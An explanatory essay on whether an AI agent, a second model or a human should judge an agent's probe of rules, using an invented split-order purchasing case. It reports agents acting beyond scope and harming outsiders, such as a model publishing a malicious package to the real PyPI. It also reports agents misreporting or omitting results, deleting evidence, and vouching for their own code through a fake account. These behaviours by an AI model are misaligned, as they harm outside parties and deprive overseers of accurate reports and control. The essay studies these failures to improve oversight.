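# Who should judge the outcome of an AI agent's probe: the agent, a second model or a human

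## What has to be judged after a probe, and who could judge it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a company database or a command line, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. It works in a loop of gathering information, taking an action and observing the outcome. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow.

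A probe is an action an agent takes to find out whether a rule or a technical limit holds. For example, an agent might try to open a folder it shouldn't have access to, or submit a form with a required field left blank. Companies have good reason to allow this, because a control that nobody tests may have stopped working long ago. But a probe that gets through has done something the rule existed to prevent. Someone then has to decide what the probe showed, whether it did damage and whether the agent had permission for it.

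Probes usually run in a sandbox, a test environment closed off from the systems people rely on, such as an isolated computer or a copy of a business system. The transcript records the instructions, the agent's actions, the results, and the model's stated reasoning, which is the text in which it works through a problem before acting. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the example of a flight-booking agent to distinguish the transcript from the outcome. The agent may end its run by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

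The question of who should judge a probe became pressing between July 21 and August 4, 2026, when three organisations disclosed that agents under test had acted on real outside systems. They were OpenAI (2026), Anthropic in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, in its *Incident Report* (2026). Meta has also reported such an incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which compared the three disclosures, the first warnings came from the attacked company, a later review of transcripts and network monitoring, and none came from an agent's own report.

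### An invented example

In an invented case, a company requires a second signature on every order above 5,000 euros, and its managers wonder whether staff could avoid the signature by splitting an order in two. They authorise an agent to test only whether the purchasing system catches two orders of 2,600 euros placed on the same day with the same supplier, and to do so only in a copy of the system.

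The copy accepts both orders without requiring a second signature. But nobody had disconnected it from the company's mail server, so it sends the supplier a real email, and the supplier ships the goods. The agent's self-report, its own account of what it did and what followed, reads "rule bypassed, no side effects".

### Three verdicts

Those five words cover two matters that need separate decisions and leave out a third.

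| Verdict | What it decides | What settles it | The error that flatters the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Whether the probe showed where a limit holds or fails | The system's response to the attempt, and a comparison case in which the limit ought to act | Taking a real but narrow result as proof of something wider |
| Harm | Whether the probe damaged anything or anyone | The state of every affected system before and after, inside and outside the sandbox, and word from the people affected | Treating damage that nobody looked for as damage that did not happen |
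| Scope | Whether the probe stayed within what someone had authorised | The written authorisation, set against a complete list of the agent's actions | Reading permission into an unclear or missing instruction |

The agent is partly right about the boundary. The order records prove that the copy let both orders through, but the conclusion "rule bypassed" is less certain. Someone may have switched off the signature check when making the copy, in which case any order would have gone through and the result has nothing to do with splitting. A single order of 5,200 euros would settle the point. If the copy holds that order for a signature but lets the split pair pass, the gap lies in how the system adds up orders. The managers would have to extend the agent's authorisation for this test, because it did not cover a third order.

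The evidence shows only that the copy accepted two same-day orders of 2,600 euros to one supplier without a second signature. The live system may differ from the copy, or an accountant may check the books each month for split orders. And if the written rule applies to each order separately, the agent didn't bypass it but found a case the rule doesn't cover.

Coding agents overstate real results in this way. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, classified 339 false or unsupported claims that agents made about their work and conceded when users challenged them. In 56 of these, the agent treated a real edit or a partial check as proof of some further effect. One agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the program it had to work with, saw the plugin start in 19 milliseconds and told the user that it should start normally.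 When the user tried again, the plugin still hung.

The purchasing agent's probe is judged harmful. The supplier has sent goods for an order that nobody meant to place, the company may owe 5,200 euros, and somebody has to arrange a return. A side effect is a change that the probe caused and that its purpose did not require. The email was a side effect, and it led to harm once the supplier acted on it. If a clerk at the supplier had queried the order first, the email would still have been a side effect, but the only harm would have been the time spent on a phone call.

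The obvious way to look for side effects is a state comparison, which lists what changed in a system between before and after the probe. Comparing the copy alone would show two new order records, which the test should produce, and perhaps nothing else. The evidence of side effects is in the mail server's log and on the supplier's dispatch note. The transcript may not help either, because the copy's software sent the email and the agent may never have seen a trace of it. So "no side effects" need not be a lie, but the agent could honestly have made the much weaker statement that it had seen none.

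Two experiments give an idea of how much damage goes unreported. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave six small, freely downloadable models database tasks with hidden hazards and used a fixed program to measure what each run destroyed. In runs that did damage, the agent failed to give a usable account of it at least one time in five, usually because it ran out of turns before writing a report. At least 4% of the reports the agents did write missed or denied the change. Both figures are minimums because the scoring program also accepted some misleading reports. Larger models may well do better.

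The other experiment used 15 models, several near the frontier. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, planted a file in the agents' workspace that ran hidden code whenever a program loaded it in place of a standard component. A monitor outside the agents' reach recorded every change to the files. The hidden code ran in 62 of 90 trials, and 49 of those 62 ended with no mention of the security problem. In 10 of them the agent also deleted or overwrote the marker the code had left, so inspecting the workspace afterwards could mislead the judge. For harm of this kind, the judge needs a running record of the changes between two snapshots, not just the snapshots themselves.

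Whoever judges the harm must also decide whether to count damage that someone later repairs. Kaya and colleagues counted only the data that stayed lost after the database's own recovery tools had run. By that standard, goods that come back undamaged would hardly count, although somebody still pays for the freight. Agents can also overstate the harm they have done. In a July 2025 case that the same paper recounts, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and told the founder that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data.

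The purchasing agent stayed within scope, at least on the most natural reading. It placed the two orders it had permission to place, and it placed them in the copy. The email left the copy, but the agent did not send it. A manager might fairly object that "in the copy only" covers effects as well as actions, but that question about the wording should be settled before the probe. The judge must decide scope separately from the other verdicts. The shipped goods do not put the agent out of scope, just as a useful finding would not have excused a test on the live system.

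The list of actions that this verdict depends on has to come from the transcript or system logs, because the agent's closing message is unreliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared each final response with the transcript. In the runs where the agent had not looked into every file, 80.4% of the responses either claimed a full review or did not mention that the review was incomplete. Even a complete list does not prevent a generous reading of the instructions, as when the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents took real companies' systems to be part of a simulated exercise.

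The verdicts can fall in almost any combination. The purchasing probe exposed a weakness and stayed in scope, but did harm. AISI found nearly the reverse in its investigation, where 19 actions went beyond the scope of the test but caused no real-world harm that AISI could identify. A single mark for the purchasing probe would leave out the shipment if it measured success, or the weakness if it measured safety. In its lessons from an earlier agent-testing exercise, AISI also recommends going beyond pass or fail and defining criteria that do not overlap. People who work with agents seem to make similar distinctions unprompted. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether the agent had permission, whether its action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it.

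*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorts failures reported by users, also separates an agent's misstatements about its own actions (679 cases, 10.3%) from its misstatements about the state of the system around it (213 cases, 3.2%). A judge who believes a misstatement about the agent's actions will get the scope verdict wrong, while one who believes a misstatement about the system is more likely to get the harm verdict wrong.

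### The candidate judges

The judge is whoever or whatever gives a verdict on the probe. Arranged by distance from the agent, the candidates are:

1. The agent itself, in the same conversation. It may rate its action in the same response or when someone asks later. "Rule bypassed, no side effects" is a judgment of this kind, and in practice it is often the only one that anybody reads.
2. The same model in a fresh conversation. It receives the transcript as material to assess, with no sign in the conversation that the actions were its own. This is the nearest form of model judge, a language model that someone asks for a verdict.
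3. A different model, perhaps from another developer.
4. A person in the same organisation, such as an internal auditor or the manager who owns the purchasing rule.
5. An outside organisation. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all turned to METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, for a review of their summer incidents.

Moving from the first candidate to the second can change the judgment, even though the model is the same. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own part of the conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Simply telling the model that it was the author had little effect.

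Separating the judge from the agent helps only if the agent cannot control the judge. An agent in AISI's tests opened a second account on the code-sharing site GitHub to vouch for its own malicious code, then publicly thanked that account for "the independent verification", as an illustration reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows.

Judges further removed from the agent tend to know less about the run. The agent has the whole run in front of it, while an outside reviewer starts with whatever the company hands over. Distance alone also doesn't give a judge new evidence. If the email left no trace in the purchasing agent's transcript, five judges who read only that transcript will all miss the shipment. The internal auditor has a better chance of discovering it by calling the supplier.

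Any of the five judges can use fixed program checks, which are scripts that apply the same test every time, so these checks have no separate place in this order. For the purchasing probe, one script could check whether the second-signature field stayed empty (boundary), another whether any message left the copy (harm), and a third whether the agent logged in anywhere else (scope). Anthropic describes a similar mixture for a customer-support agent. One check looks for a processed refund, another requires the refund the agent entered to be at most 100, and a language model grades the agent's manner with the customer.

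Anthropic describes program checks as fast, cheap and repeatable, but says they can wrongly fail an agent that does something valid their author did not foresee. Its Opus 4.5 model failed a flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the booking policy, which gave the user a better result. This weakness matters a lot for probes, because their purpose is to find what the author of a rule overlooked. A check can also wrongly count something against the agent. In one of the 90 trials with the planted file, an agent wrote its own report to the location where the hidden code would have left its marker. A check of that location alone counted the code as having run when it had not.

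A script that watched for outgoing mail would have caught the purchasing email immediately. But someone would have had to think of the mail server to write that script, and they would probably have disconnected the server instead.

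## Whether an agent can judge its own probe

Letting the agent judge its own probe takes almost no extra resources. The usual objection is that the agent has a conflict of interest, like an employee who approves their own expense claims. For an AI agent, this objection depends on three premises: training rewards the agent for a result, the verdict affects the reward, and the agent can influence the verdict.

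### The conflict of interest, premise by premise

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some models mention the score in their stated reasoning. In an excerpt OpenAI published from a test scenario about falsifying a survey, a model considers what to tell a company's board "to maximize final reward". In another excerpt, the model guesses that a language model may score how believable its answer is. OpenAI points out that the model uses "the evaluation" and "the training environment" interchangeably, so it is hard to know whether the model is trying to influence its training or has only noticed a test.

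Usually nobody scores an agent once it is at work, so the purchasing agent gets no reward for writing "rule bypassed", though it may have habits left over from training. Anthropic looked for one such habit in an assessment of its summer incidents, last updated on September 10, 2026. It used a language model to search training episodes for cases where a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. The search flagged roughly 2% to 4% of episodes across five Claude models. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes from one of these models, Claude Mythos 5, it reasoned that the tests would not check what it was doing. But the share of episodes flagged fell or stayed level as training went on, so scoring in training did not seem to be teaching the habit directly.

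In training, an agent's verdict affects its reward whenever the scorer reads the agent's final report. In ordinary use the link is looser, but the verdict can still determine whether the agent gets to finish its task. For example, an agent in a hacking exercise has to stop if it concludes that the system it is working on belongs to a real company.

Anthropic found that agents stop more readily when the penalty for stopping is smaller. One of its unreleased research models lost its target partway through an exercise and went on to attack systems outside the exercise. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model discovered that the target was gone, adding an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns every time. When the replay started later, while the model was debating whether the internet it could reach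 was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of cases.

Anthropic also tested the effect of changing the rewards by taking a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continuing its training with more tasks meant to teach limits, such as impossible tasks where the only rewarded response is to accept failure. It then measured how far the model twisted evidence to suit itself, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. This version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is the most direct evidence that rewards affect an agent's judgment, although it comes from a small set of simulated scenarios that another model graded.

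An agent that judges its own probe can shape the verdict because it writes it. The agent has less influence when there is another judge, but it still has some. For example, Mythos 5's stated reasoning misled one of the monitors that Anthropic later tried on its transcript.

### Whether a model needs interests to be biased

A sceptic can reply that the comparison with an employee fails, because rules against approving one's own expenses exist because people want money, whereas a language model wants nothing and so has no use for a good verdict.

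The premises above do not require the model to want anything, because training can make generous verdicts more common just as it can make polite replies more common. But this answer still depends on a link between verdicts and rewards, which is hard to establish for any particular agent. Experiments provide a better answer, because the bias appears in them even when the model gains nothing from a high rating.

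Khullar and colleagues call it self-attribution bias, and they measured it in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all from 2024 and 2025. The model rated an action in one of three arrangements:

- **Same turn.** The model produces the action and rates it within a single response.
- **Later turn.** The action stands in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and the user then asks for a rating.
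- **Fresh context.** The user presents the action in a new conversation, with no sign of where it came from.

In the main coding experiment, the models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests then showed which patches worked. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that many patches would be plausible but wrong.

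They scored the ratings by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a rating separates two groups. Take one working patch and one failing patch at random. If r₁ is the rating of the working patch and r₀ the rating of the failing one, then

AUROC = P(r₁ > r₀) + ½ P(r₁ = r₀).

AUROC measures how often a judge rates a working patch above a failing one, counting ties as half, so guessing scores 0.5. The model's AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when it rated its patch in a later turn and 0.89 when it did so in the same turn. The score fell mostly because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones.

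The safety experiments produced larger effects. In one, the researchers planted code comments that looked like maintainers' notes and steered the model towards insecure solutions. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the bad advice, then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, it was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation presented the patch as its own.

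In another experiment, an assistant could leak confidential documents by email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own. The opposite reversal also occurred, but five to ten times less often.

The evidence counts against self-interest as the explanation. In a fresh context, telling the model whether it or another model had written the patch typically changed the average rating by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. If the model were protecting its record, its ratings would presumably change more when it was told the patch was its own.

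The bias also often disappeared when the researchers replaced the model's own patch with another model's in the same place in the conversation. It seems to require both that position and text the model generated itself. The researchers leave the cause open, but compare the bias with commitment bias in people, who tend to put more into a failing plan because they started it.

The researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating how harmful a piece of code was, and found no consistent change in the bias.

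Every model showed the effect in at least one experiment, but not in every experiment. When the models rated how harmful essays they had not written were, seven of the ten were on average harsher on essays presented as their own.

These results suggest that a company can be misled if it tests self-grading before relying on it. The company would naturally use a stock set of examples with known answers, usually written by other models or people. With patches from another model, the AUROC was 0.99 even in the same-turn and later-turn arrangements. The company would therefore conclude that self-grading works, then get the lower figures once the agent started to rate its own actions.

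### What a fresh context fixes

The bias depends heavily on the conversation, so a company can avoid much of it by asking the same model in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues describe the failures they found as relatively easy to avoid this way. But asking within the original conversation is simpler to build, and it is cheaper because the system can reuse its processing of the earlier text.

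The purchasing company could open a new conversation, paste in the written authorisation, the order records and the agent's transcript, and ask for the boundary, harm and scope verdicts separately. The extra cost would be trivial for a single probe.

A fresh context removes only the part of the bias that comes from the conversation. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, including their own, and this preference would remain in a fresh context. The experiments Khullar and colleagues ran were also short, usually with a single action to rate, whereas a probe can run to hundreds of steps.

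### The Mythos 5 package incident

In the worst of Anthropic's summer incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and misjudged where it was during most of them. The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into a fictional company's systems to retrieve hidden text. The prompt ruled out internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment. At about action 30, the model found credentials inside the exercise that gave it access to the real internet.

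It also found setup instructions requiring the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which most people get Python software, and wait for the company's machines to install it.

Publishing the package was within the scope of the exercise only if the PyPI the model had reached was a mock-up. On the real PyPI, it would be an attack on strangers. According to Anthropic's July report, the model remarked at action 81 that the site's defences against automated sign-ups seemed "like the REAL internet". It reasoned that on the real internet its plan would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution".

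One action later, the agent concluded that the systems were simulated. It did not recognise the organisations that had issued the sites' security certificates, although they were genuine. It also took the systems' 2026 date as proof that somebody had staged them. It never systematically tested whether the systems were real.

The model then spent hundreds of actions trying to get an email address and a phone number to register an account, and briefly looked for money to pay for the phone number. Around action 1,400, it published the package. Fifteen real systems installed it before PyPI took it down less than an hour later. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of these companies leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. The model mistook the scanners for scripted actors in the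 exercise.

To test whether Mythos 5 could judge the evidence correctly, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run (the text returned after an action) on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies read 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. The acting model had clearly done so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions by Anthropic's count. In 72% of cases the acting model described the output as part of the simulation, and in the remaining 27% it didn't address whether the system was real.

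The gap between 79% and 1% probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies were answering a direct question that nobody had put to the acting model. The acting model also had reason to expect a simulation, since its prompt, which the copies did not see, said it had no internet access. The research model that lost its target offers a fairer comparison, because it was already considering this question when it met the evidence. The gap there was still large. The model read 31% of what it found as signs of a real system, while a separate copy put the figure at 66%.

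Mythos 5's answers also changed as the run went on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged this in about 88% of answers. The figure had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package.

Long runs also include compactions, in which a summary replaces the earlier conversation to save space. The figure fell to almost zero after the first compaction but rose back to about 40% after the second, so a summary is evidently not a reliable substitute for a fresh context.

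The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. Of all the results here, this one looks most like an employee covering up. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers when asked in the ordinary way, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic says the effect is not large, but takes it as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people.

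Pressing the model made its answers worse. When it conceded some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, the model first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

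Much of this may come from the model's tendency to continue what it is already doing, which is a simpler explanation than self-protection. Anthropic replayed the run from points near the harmful actions and inserted a user message limiting the model to the systems named in its task. When the message came right before the model's next move, the model stopped 90% of the time. It stopped 55% of the time when it had taken one turn since the message, and 40% of the time when it had taken three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it examined closely. This fits the results of Khullar and colleagues, since in both cases the model's own recent output influences its judgment.

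Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading. It also used tools that try to read a model's internal state. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, these tools picked up a signal that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because their output can be made up. The judge of a probe does not have to settle whether a mistake was honest or convenient, since the verdict is wrong either way. Anthropic also accepted the model's account in July before revising its verdict.

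### Obstacles that the report leaves out

A self-report can also mislead by omission. When OpenAI released two new models in November 2026, it disclosed that in two tests they had more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the behaviour in a section headed "Blocker Deception". The new models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most other alignment tests, according to a passage of the card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

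When an agent doesn't report an obstacle in ordinary work, the user gets a poor result and no explanation, but in a probe the obstacle may be what the probe was meant to find.

Suppose the copy of the purchasing system had first rejected the second order as a possible duplicate, and the agent had changed the item description and submitted it again. If the agent reported only "Rule bypassed", that would be true in a sense, but the managers would not learn that the system has a duplicate check, which blocked the first attempt. The check stops careless splitting, and the managers could extend it to stop deliberate splitting.

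In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model also tended to exceed its permissions without checking back. Self-report is an especially poor basis for judging whether such a model stayed in scope, because it may overstep and then leave that out of its report.

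### What a self-report can be used for

Still, a judge who ignores the agent's account loses information that may exist nowhere else. Logs record what an agent did but seldom why, and the right fix depends on the reason. An agent that misread its instructions needs clearer ones, while an agent that disregarded them needs tighter restrictions.

Claude Opus 4.7 gave a useful account of this kind after another of Anthropic's incidents, in which it attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. In 89% of its answers it said that the company was real, and in 75% that the model had authorisation. It mostly assumed that the company had some arrangement with the organisers, because the site was reachable from the exercise.

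Anthropic tested this explanation by changing what the model saw and replaying the run. Adding a record that showed a business several years old barely changed how often the model acted against the site, from 69% of replays to about 67%. A banner on the site forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's conduct depended on whether it thought it had permission, as its answers had suggested.

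The same kind of test showed that Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation was a poor guide to why it acted. Just before the model committed to its plan, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate at which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at around 45%. It abandoned its original route only when an added line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet.

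A judge can treat an agent's explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing the circumstance the agent cites and running the probe again. The purchasing company could do that in its copy of the system once someone has disconnected the mail server.

The agent may also be the only one to notice some effects. Anthropic's research model eventually recognised that it was inside a real company's systems, said so and stopped. Anthropic judged that one of its monitors would probably have missed the incident if the model had not described the harm, possibly because the rest of the transcript gave little sign of it.

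An agent's answers about its own probe depend partly on how people question it. Opus 4.7 claimed authorisation in three out of four answers until Anthropic asked who exactly had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system. The model then conceded every time that it had no permission. A concession to such a pointed question is weak evidence, and Anthropic warns that the answers changed with the wording. But in one reply the model also listed things it should not have done, including a request that had probably deleted a user's account. A judge can check the company's database for that account, whatever prompted the model to mention it.

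An agent's self-reports, including requests to stop, can also serve as an alarm if somebody receives them. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and correctly judged that it could not finish the exercise. It tried to abort, but a configuration error blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times, and during the run it broke into an outsider's machine.

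Newer models may be more candid about biased reasoning. When Anthropic showed Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 the transcripts of three incidents, both acknowledged at or near 100% of the time that the reasoning was biased. But they were assessing other models' runs, and Khullar and colleagues found little or no bias under that condition in the coding experiments. Anthropic makes the same reservation. It is still unclear how candid these models would be about a long run of their own.

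For now, a judge can use an agent's self-report to decide where to look and when to halt a run. If the agent admits that it caused harm or overstepped, the judge should check immediately. A denial should carry very little weight, because Mythos 5 often denied harm while it was causing it. The judge needs other evidence before clearing an agent of causing harm or exceeding its scope.

The purchasing agent could have helped more by listing each attempt it made, which attempts were blocked and which systems it had not examined. A line such as "I did not check whether the copy can send email" would have led the auditor directly to the mail server.

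## How other fields separate the tester from the judge

Accountants, security testers and medical researchers dealt with biased judges long before AI agents existed. They usually rely on separation of duties, the rule that no one person or system both performs a sensitive action and approves or checks it. Some fields only require different people to do the two jobs. Others also limit what the judge knows, or don't let the party under review choose the judge.

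Researchers have measured the effect of separating the tester from the judge in clinical trials and environmental audits, but in computing and security testing the case for it rests mostly on reasoning and experience.

| Field | Who acts | Who judges | What one side must not know or control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and computer access | The employee or program that starts a transaction | Another employee or program | Whoever starts the transaction does not hold the second key | Reasoning and long practice |
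| Penetration testing | Hired or in-house testers | The testers on weaknesses, the client on scope and incidents | Testers cannot widen their own permission | Practice |
| Threat-led tests of EU financial firms | Testers who attack live systems | Testers and defenders on the attack, a public authority on the conduct of the test | Defenders do not know about the test | Experience under an earlier framework |
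| Clinical trials | Doctors who give the treatment | Outcome assessors or a central committee | Assessors do not know who received which treatment | Blinded and unblinded assessments of the same patients |
| Environmental audits in Gujarat | Industrial plants | Outside auditors | Plants do not choose or pay their auditor | A randomised experiment |
| Aircraft certification | The manufacturer | The regulator, partly through the manufacturer's own staff | Managers should not put pressure on those staff | Official inquiries into a failure |

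### Two keys for one action

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for secure computers. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, because different programs, organisations or individuals can each hold a key, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command.

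The purchasing company's requirement for a second signature is a two-key rule. Splitting an order gets around it without forgery, because each half is small enough to need only one signature.

Requiring two keys stops an action before it happens, but the judge of a probe usually works afterwards, from records. Saltzer and Schroeder were doubtful about relying on records alone. They compare it to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily break into the cabinet, but the damage reveals the theft. They argue that computers rarely offer this protection, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the internal records of it. An agent doesn't need to be cunning to do the same. Some agents deleted or overwrote the marker that hidden code had left in their workspace, so the record has to be kept somewhere the agent cannot write.

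Control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, requires an organisation to document which duties must be split between different people and to set access rights to match. According to the accompanying discussion, staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. NIST updated the catalogue in August 2025 without changing this control.

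In the purchasing probe, the employee who gave the agent its login should therefore not be able to edit the mail server's log. Otherwise, an employee who had granted too much access could remove the proof. NIST also warns that violations can span several systems, so an organisation has to consider the systems together. An agent's rights in the purchasing system and in the company's log folder might each be reasonable, yet together allow it to hide what it did.

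Accountants used separation of duties well before computer scientists did. David Clark and David Wilson brought the practice into computer security in 1987, with purchasing as one of their examples. One employee authorises the order, a second records the arrival of the goods, a third records the invoice and a fourth approves the payment. If a different person does each step, the company's books should match its warehouse stock unless several employees conspire.

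These employees each have evidence that the others lack, because the warehouse clerk sees the goods and the accounts clerk sees the invoice. In the invented case, an accounts clerk would have noticed an invoice for goods that nobody meant to order.

None of this measures how much fraud or error the separation prevents. Saltzer and Schroeder offer their principles as lessons from experience, which work best as warnings that a design violating one deserves careful review. AC-5 explicitly aims to reduce the risk of abuse "without collusion", so two people who agree to cheat can still get around the separation.

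### Penetration tests and who supervises them

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses, which makes it the closest human counterpart to a probe. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) describes two documents that can govern such a test. An assessment plan states which systems the testers may examine, which they must leave alone and which methods they may use. Rules of engagement contain the same information but also authorise acts that the organisation's policies normally forbid, such as breaking into a server.

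The testers help write the plan but cannot change it by themselves. To deviate from it, they need specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed it or the person in command. If they are unsure what the plan covers, they should meet the organisation's contact to discuss it. If someone else owns part of the network, they usually have to consent in writing too.

Claude Mythos 5 had such a doubt when it suspected that the package site it had reached was the real one, and it resolved the doubt without asking anyone. A human tester who followed the guide would have called the contact before publishing anything.

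Under Scarfone and colleagues' guide, testers still analyse their own findings, discard false alarms and look for the causes of each weakness. But the plan must define what counts as an incident and who may restart the test after one. The guide recommends that testers stop work on the affected systems after an incident until the client has dealt with it and approved a restart. So the testers largely keep the boundary verdict, where inside knowledge helps most, while the client controls scope and has a say in judging harm.

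That division suits the purchasing probe quite well. The agent can explain how it got two orders past the signature check, and anyone can repeat the attempt. But the agent has no special knowledge of whether the supplier shipped goods or what the managers meant by "in the copy only".

The guide also describes how an assessor can confirm a weakness, either by hand or by running another automated tool. The second tool is quick but often produces the same false alarms as the first, so manual examination is usually more accurate, although it can take a long time. Outside assessors may bring an independent view that employees cannot offer, but the organisation has to give strangers access to its systems. The guide therefore recommends vetting them and asking them to accept some of the risk, including possible liability for damage.

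The EU has turned much of this into law for important financial firms, such as the largest banks, exchanges and insurers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) governs threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate the attackers a firm is most likely to face. These tests run on live systems, with at least 12 weeks for the active attack. The regulation mirrors TIBER-EU, an earlier framework from Europe's central banks, and divides the work among several parties:

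- The testers, or red team, carry out the attack.
- The blue team defends the firm and does not know that a test is under way.
- A small control team inside the firm knows about the test and manages it.
- The public authority appoints a test manager and at least one alternate, and takes part in every phase.

The secrecy keeps the test realistic. Defenders who know that a test is coming are likely to be more alert than usual, which changes the result. Scarfone and colleagues write that administrators sometimes tighten their settings for an announced test and loosen them again afterwards. If the purchasing company wanted to know whether its clerks notice split orders, it would have to keep the probe secret from them too.

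Secrecy is also dangerous because a defender may mistake the test for a real attack and escalate. The control team therefore has to learn of any detection and contain the escalation if necessary. The purchasing company had nobody in this role. An employee who knew about the probe and watched for signs that it had escaped the copy could have called the supplier before the goods left.

If the authority agrees, the control team may also help testers who get stuck, for example by giving them access to an internal network. This affects the boundary verdict, because testers who received a login from the firm have shown what an attacker could do with it, but not that an attacker could get it.

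The regulation allows firms to use their own employees as testers, but a firm must contract external testers every three tests. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal, so adding one consultant to an in-house team does not satisfy this requirement. The threat intelligence provider, which works out who might attack the firm and how, must always come from outside. If the same company supplies both the intelligence and the testers, it must keep the two groups of staff apart.

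External testers also need at least five references from earlier assignments and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. Their team must include a manager with at least five years of experience and two other testers with at least two years each.

After the attack, the red team (the testers) and the blue team (the defenders) each write a report, then replay the attack together. The testers know everything they tried, and the defenders know what they noticed. An action that appears in only one report is worth investigating, since either the defenders missed it or the testers left it out.

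By following each phase of the test, the authority can assess whether the firm met the requirements for the test and issue an attestation, which is narrower than a general verdict on the firm's security. The European Commission encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same firm during the test, partly because the exercise is meant to help the firm learn. A firm may well be more open about its weaknesses with someone who is not its supervisor.

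The regulation's preamble says several of these choices are based on experience under TIBER-EU. It cites no comparison of tests with and without the authority's involvement, so the scheme is better evidence of what regulators consider prudent than of what makes verdicts more accurate.

### Hiding the treatment from the assessor

In a clinical trial, doctors give some patients a new treatment and others a standard one or a placebo. An outcome assessor then decides how each patient has done. A blinded assessor does not know which treatment the patient received.

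Blinding is mainly a precaution against bias in honest assessors, who may hope or expect that the new treatment works. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* describes this bias as conscious or unconscious, and often in favour of the experimental treatment. Like the self-attribution bias in language models, it can appear without any reward for a favourable verdict.

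Hróbjartsson's *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* explains that a more reliable way to measure this bias is to study trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome in the same patients. Comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones is less reliable because the blinded trials may also be larger and better run.

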